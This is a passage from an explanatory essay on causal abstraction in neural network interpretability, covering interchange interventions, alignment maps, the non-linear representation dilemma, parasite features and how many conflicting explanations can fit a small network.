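They prove that a rule that meets all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the data. Suppose an action counts as intervention $d$. By D4, its result contains no dependencies that the model rules out, so some intervention in the model, if necessary one that resets every variable, predicts exactly this result. Call it $d^*$. By D3, we can add $d^*$ to the interventions under consideration without affecting whether the action counts as $d$. By D1, the action also counts as $d^*$. By D2, $d$ and $d^*$ must then have the same predicted result, which is the result we observed. So an action can count as $d$ only if the prediction for $d$ comes true.

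Omar's second attempt shows how this protects Sofia's prediction about B. Her model can describe the result perfectly as "set A to 1 and B to 5", so the attempt counts as that intervention and can't also count as "set B to 5".

To let experiments refute a model, we have to give up at least one of the conditions. If we give up D2, an action that changes several variables can count as an intervention on each of them. Omar's second attempt then refutes Sofia's model even if A does cause B, because he clumsily changed both. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case where every available action changes two variables in a coordinated way. On this reading, the model with the true causal direction fails and the one with the reversed direction passes.

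If we give up D1, we can count only perfect interventions, which set a variable regardless of its usual causes. Their example is again total cholesterol. Suppose a heart disease score equals twice LDL, minus HDL, plus noise. In ordinary data, each extra unit of total cholesterol then goes with a score half a unit higher on average. An action that adds one unit of LDL raises total cholesterol by one and the score by two. If that action counts as raising total cholesterol, its result refutes the model that predicts half a unit. On the circular reading, only actions that raise LDL and HDL equally would count, and the model is always right about those.

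Another option is to count only the simplest way to carry out an intervention. If we want to know how a week of smoking affects the heart, we should exclude participants who also start exercising to make up for it. But someone has to decide which way is simplest. In another example, a person moves to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions give a reward of +1 and the other gives −1, so a simple model predicts that going left gives +1 two thirds of the time. If the simplest way to go left is to choose a left position at random, the model passes. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always ends up at the position with −1, and the model fails.

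Giving up the other conditions is less promising. Jørgensen and colleagues found a rule that violates only D3, but they don't expect it to be useful. If only D4 is dropped, any model with an arrow between every pair of variables passes as long as it fits the observations. They conclude that experiments can refute a causal model only relative to assumptions about which actions count as interventions. A failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the model or those assumptions are wrong.

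### Where neural networks are an exception

Jørgensen and colleagues think that theories of causal abstraction only move the problem down a level, and so have a regress of their own. In these theories, the map $\omega$ determines which high-level intervention each low-level one corresponds to. But to know which actions count as low-level interventions, we would presumably need an even more detailed model, and so on without end.

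They make an exception for neural networks, where the meaning of intervening on a neuron seems to be beyond doubt. Engineers build the network to be a causal model, so we already know which model is right at the level of neurons. The circular reading does no harm there. Rival models of the neurons would also pass, but we have independent reasons to ignore them.

This supports the argument's premise that we can manipulate a network exactly. But it only removes the ambiguity from interventions such as "set neuron $h_1$ to 16". What counts as "set S to 9" still depends on the alignment map, because no engineer put S into the network. The ambiguity is worse for variables that describe behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues mention an intervention to make a language model more honest. Developers could train the model on human ratings or on a list of written principles, and people share no intuition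 about whether these are the same intervention.

An abstraction can also leave some of an explanation's claims untested. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a low-level variable is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a simple model describes it with two independent binary digits. Every intervention on the variable fixes both digits. The simple model agrees with the low-level model on these interventions, so it satisfies one of their definitions. But it also implies that we could set the second digit to 0 while the first stays random. No available intervention does that. Setting the variable to 1, for example, makes both digits 0.

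### Maps that learn to pass the test

Researchers who test explanations of networks can end up in Sofia's position. In the addition network, swapping neuron $h_1$ gave 16 where the explanation predicted 12. We kept the explanation and decided that $h_1$ also carried $c$, so swapping it changed more than S. We then looked for a direction that carried S alone. Sofia used the same excuse when she told Omar that he had intervened on A as well.

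In our case the excuse was justified. The direction $u$ gave the predicted output for every base and every source without further adjustment, whereas Sofia judged each attempt by its own result. No choice of direction could have made the rival explanation, that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first, pass the test.

The general theory has the same safeguard. Geiger and colleagues stipulate what activations mean, based on the inputs that produce them. A researcher can choose this map freely, but the same map has to work for every swap. The way the network computes may make that impossible, so the result can still be negative.

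The safeguard is weaker when an algorithm such as DAS learns the map, because the algorithm optimises the same agreement that IIA then measures. If the learning and the measurement use the same swaps, part of a high score may only show that the search succeeded. This risk grows as the map becomes more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports near-perfect alignment with sufficiently complex maps, even for networks that can't solve the task.

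The natural reply is to hold out some of the interventions. Researchers learn the map on one set of input pairs, freeze it, and score it on other pairs. The frozen map determines in advance which change counts as "set S to 9", whatever output follows. In the terms of the impossibility result, this gives up D1. For example, a direction at about −33.7 degrees in the addition network produced the predicted output of 12 for a single pair by coincidence. If the map is frozen at 45 degrees, a swap along that direction doesn't count as setting S, even though it gives the right output. Predictions can now fail, and researchers can't explain away a failure by choosing a new direction afterwards.

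It also matters which pairs researchers hold out. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a method for locating an explanation's variables in a network, uses two test sets for each variable, one where the source changes the variable's value and one where it doesn't. Earlier work mixed the two kinds of pair, which can hide a complete failure. In the addition network, swapping neuron $h_2$ never affects the output, so the swap scores 100 percent on pairs where the base and the source have the same S and 0 percent on pairs where they differ. If nine tenths of the test pairs have the same S, this useless alignment gets an IIA of 90 percent. Swapping $u$ scores 100 percent on both kinds of pair.

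I think of held-out pairs as a good answer to coincidence.

They protect less against a map that has learned to do part of the explanation's computation itself, because such a map could do the same on new pairs.

### Activations with the same meaning must have the same effects

Even a frozen map can leave "set S to 9" ambiguous, if several activations stand for 9 and have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, discuss the requirement that rules this out, which they call the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level states may translate to the same high-level state only if they have the same high-level consequences. For a network without randomness, let $F(v)$ be the state we get by applying every variable's rule once to the state $v$. The condition is then that, for all states $v_1$ and $v_2$,

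$$\tau(v_1) = \tau(v_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(F(v_1)) = \tau(F(v_2))$$

Suppose the whole hidden layer of the addition network stands for S, and we read off its value as $(h_1 + h_2)/2$. The inputs (4, 5, 7) and (3, 6, 1) both have an S of 9. The first gives the activations 16 and 2, and the second gives 10 and 8. If we copy both activations into the run on (1, 2, 3), the output is 16 with the first pair and 10 with the second. The layer violates the condition because it also carries $c$, but the component along $u$ satisfies it, since it is $9\sqrt{2}$ for both inputs.

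The condition allows an explanation to ignore differences that have no consequences. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. We can merge crimson and scarlet into "red" because the bird pecks at both. If it pecked only at crimson, showing it something red would no longer determine whether it pecks.

 

In Xia and Bareinboim's example, insurance companies offer two cheap plans and an expensive one. They approve 90 percent of claims under the expensive plan and the first cheap plan, but 10 percent under the second cheap plan. An analyst who merges the cheap plans can't predict the effect of giving someone a cheap plan, because it depends on which one they get.

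Projected abstractions, proposed for such cases, treat "cheap" as a random mixture of the two plans. In the example, one company sells the first cheap plan four times as often as the second, and the other company does the reverse. A cheap plan then leads to approval 74 percent of the time at the first company and 26 percent at the second. The simple model is now consistent, but it needs a link from the company to the approval that bypasses the type of plan, whereas in the full model the company matters only through the plan it sells. An explanation of a network that mixed activations in this way could be right on average and still fail to predict the result of a particular swap.

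The model of total cholesterol also violates the condition, but we miss this under the circular reading because we count only the diets for which the model is right.

Xia and Bareinboim note that researchers usually assume the condition and can rarely verify it, because they don't know the true mechanisms. It is also likely to fail when people compress data without checking whether the lost details matter. We do know a network's mechanisms, so we can test the condition directly. We take two sources that have the same value of S, swap each into the same base, and compare the outputs. We use the explanation's map to establish that the two sources share a value, but we don't need its prediction of the output. If the outputs differ, no rule for computing the output from S and the rest of the base can be right under that map.

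We could test every case for the addition network, because numbers from 0 to 9 give only 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. GPT-2 divides text into pieces from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it has roughly $10^{47}$ possible prompts of only ten pieces. One pair of sources with different effects refutes a map, but no feasible number of successes can rule out a failure elsewhere. The premise that we can test for agreement in the network is therefore true for large networks only in the weak sense that we can find disagreement if we happen to test the right swap.

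*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a practical way to narrow the claim. The method groups inputs by whether their activations can be swapped with the results the explanation predicts, and picks out groups in which nearly all swaps succeed. It then trains a classifier to recognise further inputs of the same kind. Researchers can then claim that the explanation holds for some inputs and look for a better one for the others. On a small logic task, repeating the procedure helped to refine the explanation. For inputs outside the analysed sample, though, the claim depends on the classifier, and researchers have to test its output with more swaps.

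## How an unrestricted translation lets any algorithm fit any network

In the addition network, the explanation that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first failed under every alignment map, because the hidden layer had lost the difference between $a$ and $b$. Larger networks usually keep far more information about their inputs. Denis Sutter and three colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a flexible enough map can then make almost any explanation pass.

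DAS describes a layer with rotated coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. We can use any function $\phi$ that turns a layer's activations into equally many new numbers and that we can reverse exactly. The swap is then

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(P_0\,\phi(h(b)) + P_1\,\phi(h(s))\big)$$

If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the DAS formula. The other rules stay the same, so a single map still has to work for every base and source.

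### The theorem and its five assumptions

The theorem concerns any algorithm and any network that together meet five assumptions. For every such pair, there is an alignment map under which the two agree on all interchange interventions. This includes swaps of several variables at once, and swaps that copy activations from a run that already contained a swap. The assumptions are:

1. We can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of images made of pixels.
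2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some activations in that layer make the rest of the network give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that fits the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
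5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The paper proves that a language model built like GPT-2 with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The researchers also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may contain words that it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

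None of the five assumptions concerns how the network gets its answers, so the theorem covers the right explanation and every wrong one that gives the same answers. Suppose someone claims that an adding network copies $a$ into a variable $V$, then outputs the correct total if $V$ equals $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. Without a swap, $V$ always equals $a$, so this explanation gets every answer right. If the network meets the assumptions, some map makes the explanation pass every swap test too.

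### Why a perfect map exists

The proof constructs the map. The main idea is easiest to see with one hidden layer and one variable.

Each ordinary input produces its own pattern of activations in the layer. The map assigns every pattern an identification number and encodes that number in each of the new coordinates, so any single coordinate identifies the input. The coordinate that stands for the variable therefore determines the variable's value, since we can look up the input and run the algorithm on it.

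In a swap, we replace that one coordinate with its value from the source and keep the base's values everywhere else. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we are still free to decide which activations the map should turn it back into. The mixture identifies both inputs, so we can calculate the explanation's prediction from it. We then choose activations that make the rest of the network give the predicted answer.

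The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A small enough change to them leaves the answer the same, so a whole region of activations gives that answer. The mixtures can be listed, and a region contains more points than any list, so each mixture can have its own activations and the map stays reversible. For a network with several layers, the proof repeats this construction at each layer, and the spare neurons carry information about the earlier variables forward.

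For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the explanation that adds $b$ and $c$ first predicts 13. In a network that keeps all three numbers separate, the map can turn the mixture into activations that produce 13. For the explanation that adds $a$ and $b$ first, another map turns its mixture into activations that produce 12. The map works like a table already filled in with the explanation's predictions, and the network only needs to be able to output 12 or 13.

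The safeguards against circular readings of interventions do not rule out this map. It is fixed in advance and works for every swap. Two sources with the same value of the variable also have the same effect on a given base, because the map produces the predicted answer for both.

### What happened when researchers trained flexible maps

The proof shows only that a map exists, so the researchers trained three kinds of map to test whether one could be found. The simplest uses whole neurons. The next is the rotation from DAS, which in their version may also include a reflection. The most flexible is a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the space of activations in complicated ways but still has an exact inverse.

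Their first task, taken from the DAS paper, uses two pairs of objects. The researchers trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and scored them on 10,000 others. With rotations, the explanation with one variable per pair fits much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the network no longer holds these variables separately by then. With a reversible network as the map, the explanation scores almost perfectly in all three layers, so the scores no longer give evidence of where the variables are.

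They also tried networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent, where guessing would give about 50.

The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because they don't solve the task. They can still score well because every test includes a swap, through which the map can insert the right answer. If the base and source were the same input, the network's accuracy would fall back to chance. Reporting a network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would therefore expose this kind of failure.

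In the second task, the one about names, the explanation has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and it outputs the other person's name. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. They used four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the explanation could be aligned with all four.

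The alignment was perfect at every model size when the weights were random. It was worse for the two small models after training, perhaps because training concentrates their activations in a few directions, which makes information harder to extract. If IIA measured how well the explanation describes what a model has learned, it should not be highest before training.

The largest model starts to master the task at around training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers gives nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before the model is trained. Reversible networks with one or two layers reach this only later in training, and rotations come close only once the model is fully trained.

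The flexible maps failed to fit one explanation, the rival that DAS had already rejected, which copies the first object before comparing anything. Its IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. A suitable map must exist if the theorem's assumptions hold, so the researchers looked for the reason. Their reversible network could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99 percent accuracy, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55 percent even on the swaps it had trained on. The network being explained still distinguishes the objects, but it places inputs very close together when they agree on both comparisons, so the map would have had to memorise tiny differences. In practice, flexible maps seem to fit explanations whose variables are easy to compute from the activations, which is a weaker result than the theorem's but still a serious problem.

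The most worrying experiment uses networks whose algorithm we know. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. The "either side" algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two pairs both match, then answers "true" if either check succeeds. The "middle first" algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers "true" if both checks succeed. Both algorithms give the same answer on every input. The researchers trained one network to hold the variables of "either side" in its second layer, and another to hold those of "middle first", then tested both explanations on each network.

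| Algorithm built into the network | Kind of map | IIA of the built-in algorithm | IIA of the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side | Rotation | Perfect | About 75% |
| Either side | Reversible network | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Middle first | Rotation | Perfect | About 65% |
| Middle first | Reversible network | Perfect | Perfect |

With rotations, IIA picks out the algorithm that the researchers built in. With the more flexible map, it no longer tells the two apart.

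### Testing the map on new inputs

An obvious reply is that these maps are overfitted, meaning they have memorised their training data. The paper describes the map in its proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and says that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis.

In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but the names in them had also appeared in training. The researchers repeated the experiment on the largest model, using test names that had not appeared in training. They could no longer find an alignment for the model with random weights. The paper's discussion reports only this failure, but its appendix shows that the trained model still scored perfectly with a reversible network and fairly well with a rotation. Testing on new names is therefore an improvement, because it can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

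New inputs may not distinguish a right explanation of a trained model from a wrong one. In the experiment with three pairs, each object was a set of random numbers, so the test contained objects the map had never seen. The wrong algorithm still scored almost perfectly, because a map that has learned to compare objects can also compare new ones.

### Limiting how complex the map can be

Researchers had a similar debate about probes. If a probe is powerful enough, it may compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations, and its success then shows little about the network. Some proposed checking how much a probe can memorise. Others proposed reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the data it allows. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the probing literature never settled this debate.

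The same proposals would also help with alignment maps. In the largest Pythia model, the map needed for a perfect score becomes simpler as training goes on, which fits the idea that the model gradually represents the variable more directly. But suppose one explanation scores 90 percent with a rotation, and a rival scores 100 percent with a reversible two-layer network. To choose between them, we would have to decide how much added accuracy justifies an extra layer, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify.

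The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps, which is already common practice. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that three widely used methods, DAS with rotations, principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, all produce linear features, whose values we read by projecting the activations onto a line. This practice assumes that networks store concepts in linear form, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

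Rotations do give the more believable results in these experiments. Tests using them identified the built-in algorithms, and in the largest Pythia model their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. The researchers say that these results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify this intuition. They also note that IIA with rotations sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may add some ability that the model lacks.

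Allowing only linear maps can also hide a real mechanism. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in their magnitude, so a linear map can't separate the two. But Geiger and his co-authors knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

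Researchers disagree about what counts as an example of non-linear encoding. One team found that language models place the days of the week on a circle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites this work as evidence of non-linear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues cite it as an example of features that are linear but need more than one dimension.

The dilemma in the title is that neither a restricted map nor a flexible one gives a clear answer. If an explanation fails when the map is limited to rotations, the network may not use the variable, or it may store the variable in a form that rotations can't reach. If the explanation then passes with a more flexible map, we still don't know which of these is true.

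### Linear maps can also invent variables

Even a rotation can make a wrong explanation pass. We can see this by adding a third hidden neuron to the addition network:

$$h_1 = a + b + c \qquad h_2 = a + b - c \qquad h_3 = \sqrt{2}\,(a - b) \qquad \text{output} = h_1$$

The new neuron has no effect on the output, but the layer now keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ apart. Suppose we swap the component along the direction $(3, -1, -\sqrt{2})$. The squared length of this direction is 12, so the swap changes $h_1$ by

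$$\frac{3}{12}\big(3\,\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2 - \sqrt{2}\,\Delta h_3\big) = \Delta b + \Delta c$$

where $\Delta$ means the source's value minus the base's value. The output becomes the base's $a$ plus the source's $b + c$. With our usual base and source it is 13, as the rival explanation predicts, and the prediction is also right for every other pair. Without the third neuron, no map of any kind could achieve this. A neuron that the network never uses has raised the rival's IIA to 100 percent.

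*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the theorem, shows that something similar can happen in language models. It describes an imagined model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but isn't connected to anything later in the model. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An absurd explanation of this model would be that it follows men with "is" and women with "are". But if we swap activations along a direction halfway between the idle neuron and the verb direction, the swap carries over the gender recorded in the neuron and pushes the verb towards singular or plural. The explanation therefore passes the test, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb's number.

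They call such a variable a parasite feature, and prove that one can arise without an artificial neuron if one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are tight compared with the distances involved. The groups have to be tight because swapping two inputs from the same group shifts the activations slightly, and this shift must not flip the output. The proof covers all reversible linear maps, with a stricter version for rotations.

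The researchers found parasite features in two real models by applying a rotation and then a reversible linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1b, swapping gender strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs in sentences not used to train the map. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

The second case could have misled people, unlike the explanation about gender, which nobody would believe. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right. A published benchmark suggests that a model might do this with a variable for whether to carry a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64, because the ones digits add up to more than 9, but not in 18 + 11. Replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts to find the variable with rotations had failed, but the slightly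 more flexible map produced the predicted changes.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the two dimensions found with the map. Removing them from the activations lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. This is strong evidence that the model does not use the two dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

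They also moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the model's answers. For a variable that a model does use, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the activations from ordinary inputs lie in the regions that produce those inputs' outputs. For the supposed carry variable, the activations for sums with and without a carry differ along one diagonal, but the answer changes along the other. The model may still represent the carry in another way, perhaps non-linearly.

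Both checks are interventions, so interventions can expose some false alignments that IIA misses. But to interpret the checks, we need an idea of what a real variable should look like, for example that the network needs it for the task, and agreement under swaps doesn't give us one.

### The older worry that everything computes everything

Geiger and colleagues trace a similar problem in philosophy to Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, who attacked the simple view that a physical system implements a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states. On that view, a rock warming in the sun can run a program that goes from state A to state B and back to A, because we can label the rock's first state A, its second B and its third A.

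David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts for the parts of the computation's state, and those parts affect one another as the computation requires. Many philosophers expected causal requirements like these to block the argument, since a list of labels doesn't specify what the rock would have done in a different state.

Causal abstraction makes such requirements precise. If we allow any map, networks can meet even these requirements for every algorithm, so Geiger and his co-authors see the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument.

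They respond by defining implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. The claim that a network implements an algorithm under rotations is stronger than the claim that it does so under all reversible functions. They are willing to accept even the weakest claim as a kind of implementation, since the map would in principle let us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

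Their example is a small circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. It records whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but not whether the second pair matches. We can work that out from the two recorded values, because the answer is "true" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. A reversible map can therefore turn this circuit into one that checks each pair separately. Many people would still deny that the original circuit works that way. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation.

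In their view, a good explanation helps us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying that she checks each pair separately. We should then expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If the map between the explanation and the child's brain has little to do with how her brain works, we have no reason to expect this. They cite experiments on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task.

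They also write that reversible neural networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. This matches the results for the explanation that copies the first object, but for the other explanations the learned maps were close to perfect.

I find their emphasis on prediction convincing, partly because we can check predictions without an answer key. But predictions can't always show us which explanation is right. The two algorithms for three pairs give the same answer on every possible input, so as long as the network answers correctly, both predict its behaviour equally well. They could still make different predictions about further training, but we would need additional assumptions to derive them, because an algorithm alone doesn't specify how a network will learn.

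### What the definition has to assume about encoding

The definition needs an assumption about encoding to rule out the maps in the theorem. The network must store the explanation's variables in a form that some limited class of maps can read and replace, and these maps must be too weak to perform the explanation's computation themselves. The second premise of the argument for ending the regress was that being correct means nothing more than agreeing with the network under matching interventions. Given the theorem, this premise can hold only for agreement under an allowed map.

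We can't use swaps alone to decide which maps to allow, because we need a map before we can swap a variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* asks what we can learn about encoding from tests that already assume an answer. It suggests comparing the results of different kinds of map, but gives no rule for interpreting the comparison. It advises deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features are linear.

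That reason would have to come from somewhere else. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and grammar in which researchers located variables with linear maps. It would be surprising if linear maps worked so often by accident. But, as Geiger and colleagues point out, all of these studies assumed that any variables present would be linear. The studies therefore could not show how many non-linear variables they had missed.

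## When several incompatible explanations pass the same test

Even if researchers agree to allow only rotations as alignment maps, several explanations of the same network can still pass. For example, in the addition network with an unused third neuron, the rival explanation, which computes $T = b + c$ first, passes if we place $T$ along the direction $(3, -1, -\sqrt{2})$.

The rival even meets the full definition. The direction $(1, 1, \sqrt{2})$ is at right angles to the first one and carries only $a$, so it can represent the rival's other variable, a copy of $a$. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the rival predicts 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if we swap only this copy and 4 + 5 + 7 = 16 if we swap both variables. The network outputs 9 and 16, and its outputs match the rival's predictions for every other pair of base and source too. The original explanation, with $S = a + b$ and a copy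 of $c$, also passes all its tests along its own directions.

These two explanations can both have a perfect score because they make predictions about different changes to the activations. If they predicted different outputs for the same change, they couldn't both score perfectly, since a swap has only one outcome. Each correctly describes what happens when we change the network along certain directions. They conflict only if we also claim that the network reaches its total in only one way, which is how most people would understand "the network adds $a$ and $b$ first".

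### Explanations that differ without conflicting

Many cases of multiple explanations are harmless because one explanation is a simplified version of another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) prove that if one explanation abstracts a network and a second explanation abstracts the first, the second also abstracts the network. A network with a detailed correct explanation therefore also has coarser correct ones, and nobody has to choose between them. The BERT model that stored two words instead of their relation is an example.

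Neither explanation of the addition network simplifies the other, because we can't work out $a + b$ from $a$ and $b + c$, or $b + c$ from $c$ and $a + b$.

Circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the pruning algorithm ACDC on five Pythia models with a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency ranges, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. Three runs per condition on each model produced 75 circuits.

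The models may copy rare and common words in a similar way, even though the circuits for them had different connections. Connections that ACDC had kept for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also suggested that activations from one range could replace those from another.

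To check that their tests could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. This makes the result for the copying task more believable, although the tests could have missed differences between word positions or inside a component.

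### How many explanations fit a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for conflicting explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics. Explanations are identifiable under a method if only one explanation can meet the method's criteria.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways:

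- **Starting from an algorithm.** They took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values, using IIA as the test. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, counting only those they class as minimal, and both formulas had some.
- **Starting from a circuit.** They looked for parts of the network that compute XOR when run alone, and found 85. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 possible sets of labels on average, or about 45,500 in total.

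Only the first search is directly relevant to the interventional definition. The second search never swaps activations, and its total includes labels that a single swap could distinguish. An example comes from another XOR network of the same size, for which Méloux and colleagues list all the labels of one circuit. One neuron in the first layer computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and another computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer can be labeled either "OR of these two" or "copy of NAND".

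The labels differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input produces. We can create this combination by running the network on (1, 1) and copying in the NOR neuron's activation from (0, 0). The neuron in the next layer then takes a value that fits only one of the labels.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They tested only two algorithms here, so most of the 159 mappings differ only in placement. The test is also easy to pass, because XOR's four possible inputs give just 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and their formula for IIA swaps one variable at a time.

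Swapping several variables together, as the full definition requires, can give different results from swapping them one at a time. In the second XOR network, four of 56 possible formulas passed. One of the four computes NAND and OR, and outputs 1 if both are 1. The network's first layer has three neurons, P, Q and R. P stands for NAND, and either Q or R can stand for OR. Both placements score perfectly when we swap one variable at a time.

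Now consider a state in which Q has its activation from the input (1, 0), while P and R have theirs from (0, 0). We can reach it in two ways:

1. We run the network on (0, 0) and copy in Q from (1, 0). If Q stands for OR, then OR and NAND are both 1, and the formula predicts an output of 1. This placement has a perfect score, so the network does output 1.
2. We run the network on (1, 0) and copy in P and R from (0, 0). If R stands for OR, then OR is 0, and the formula predicts an output of 0. But the activations are the same as before, so the network outputs 1.

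The placement in R therefore fails when we swap both variables. The placement in Q fails by the same argument with Q and R exchanged. Two incompatible explanations pass the weaker test, and the full definition rejects both. It would probably reject some of the 159 mappings too, though we can't tell how many from the published count.

The ambiguity grows with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. For circuits with labels, the median rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logic gates (up to four) at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Large language models have far more neurons but also far more tasks, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

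Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits that reproduce what the last layers do in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. So the ambiguity of circuits isn't limited to logic gates, but again they didn't use swaps.

Larger models also provide some evidence of uniqueness. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the task about names in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differ only in their random seed. They replaced the activations of sets of attention heads with those from another prompt to find the smallest set that reliably carries the answer. In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set had three heads.

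This question is narrower than which algorithm a model uses, and the answer depends on what counts as "reliably". If a set has to succeed in more than 95 percent of swaps, some of the five models need three heads. Still, the result shows that a search with interchange interventions can end with a single answer when researchers specify the kind of explanation they want.

### Two pathways to the same output

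*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check completely. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the output is $Y = A \text{ or } B$. The output therefore always equals the input, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

The candidate explanations are circuits that contain neither node, only $A$, only $B$, or both. To run a circuit, we fix any node outside it at 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 1. The other three give the right output for both inputs, so we can't choose between them from their behaviour alone.

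If we prefer the smallest circuit, we can discard the one with both nodes, but $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are still tied. Exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the system unchanged, so only a preference that treats the two nodes differently from the start can break the tie.

The tie disappears when we set $A$ and $B$ separately. A circuit predicts that changing a node outside it has no effect.

| Input $X$ | Intervention | Actual output | $\{A\}$ predicts | $\{B\}$ predicts | $\{A, B\}$ predicts |
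|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right in every row. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 is an interchange intervention, because $A$ has the value 1 on the other input. IIA can therefore separate candidates that look the same when we only run them as circuits.

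A coarser explanation also passes the test. It has one variable, $V$, which copies $X$ and determines the output, and it places $V$ in $A$ and $B$ together. If we swap both nodes at once, the output always matches the explanation's prediction. But this explanation simplifies the one with both nodes, so the two don't conflict.

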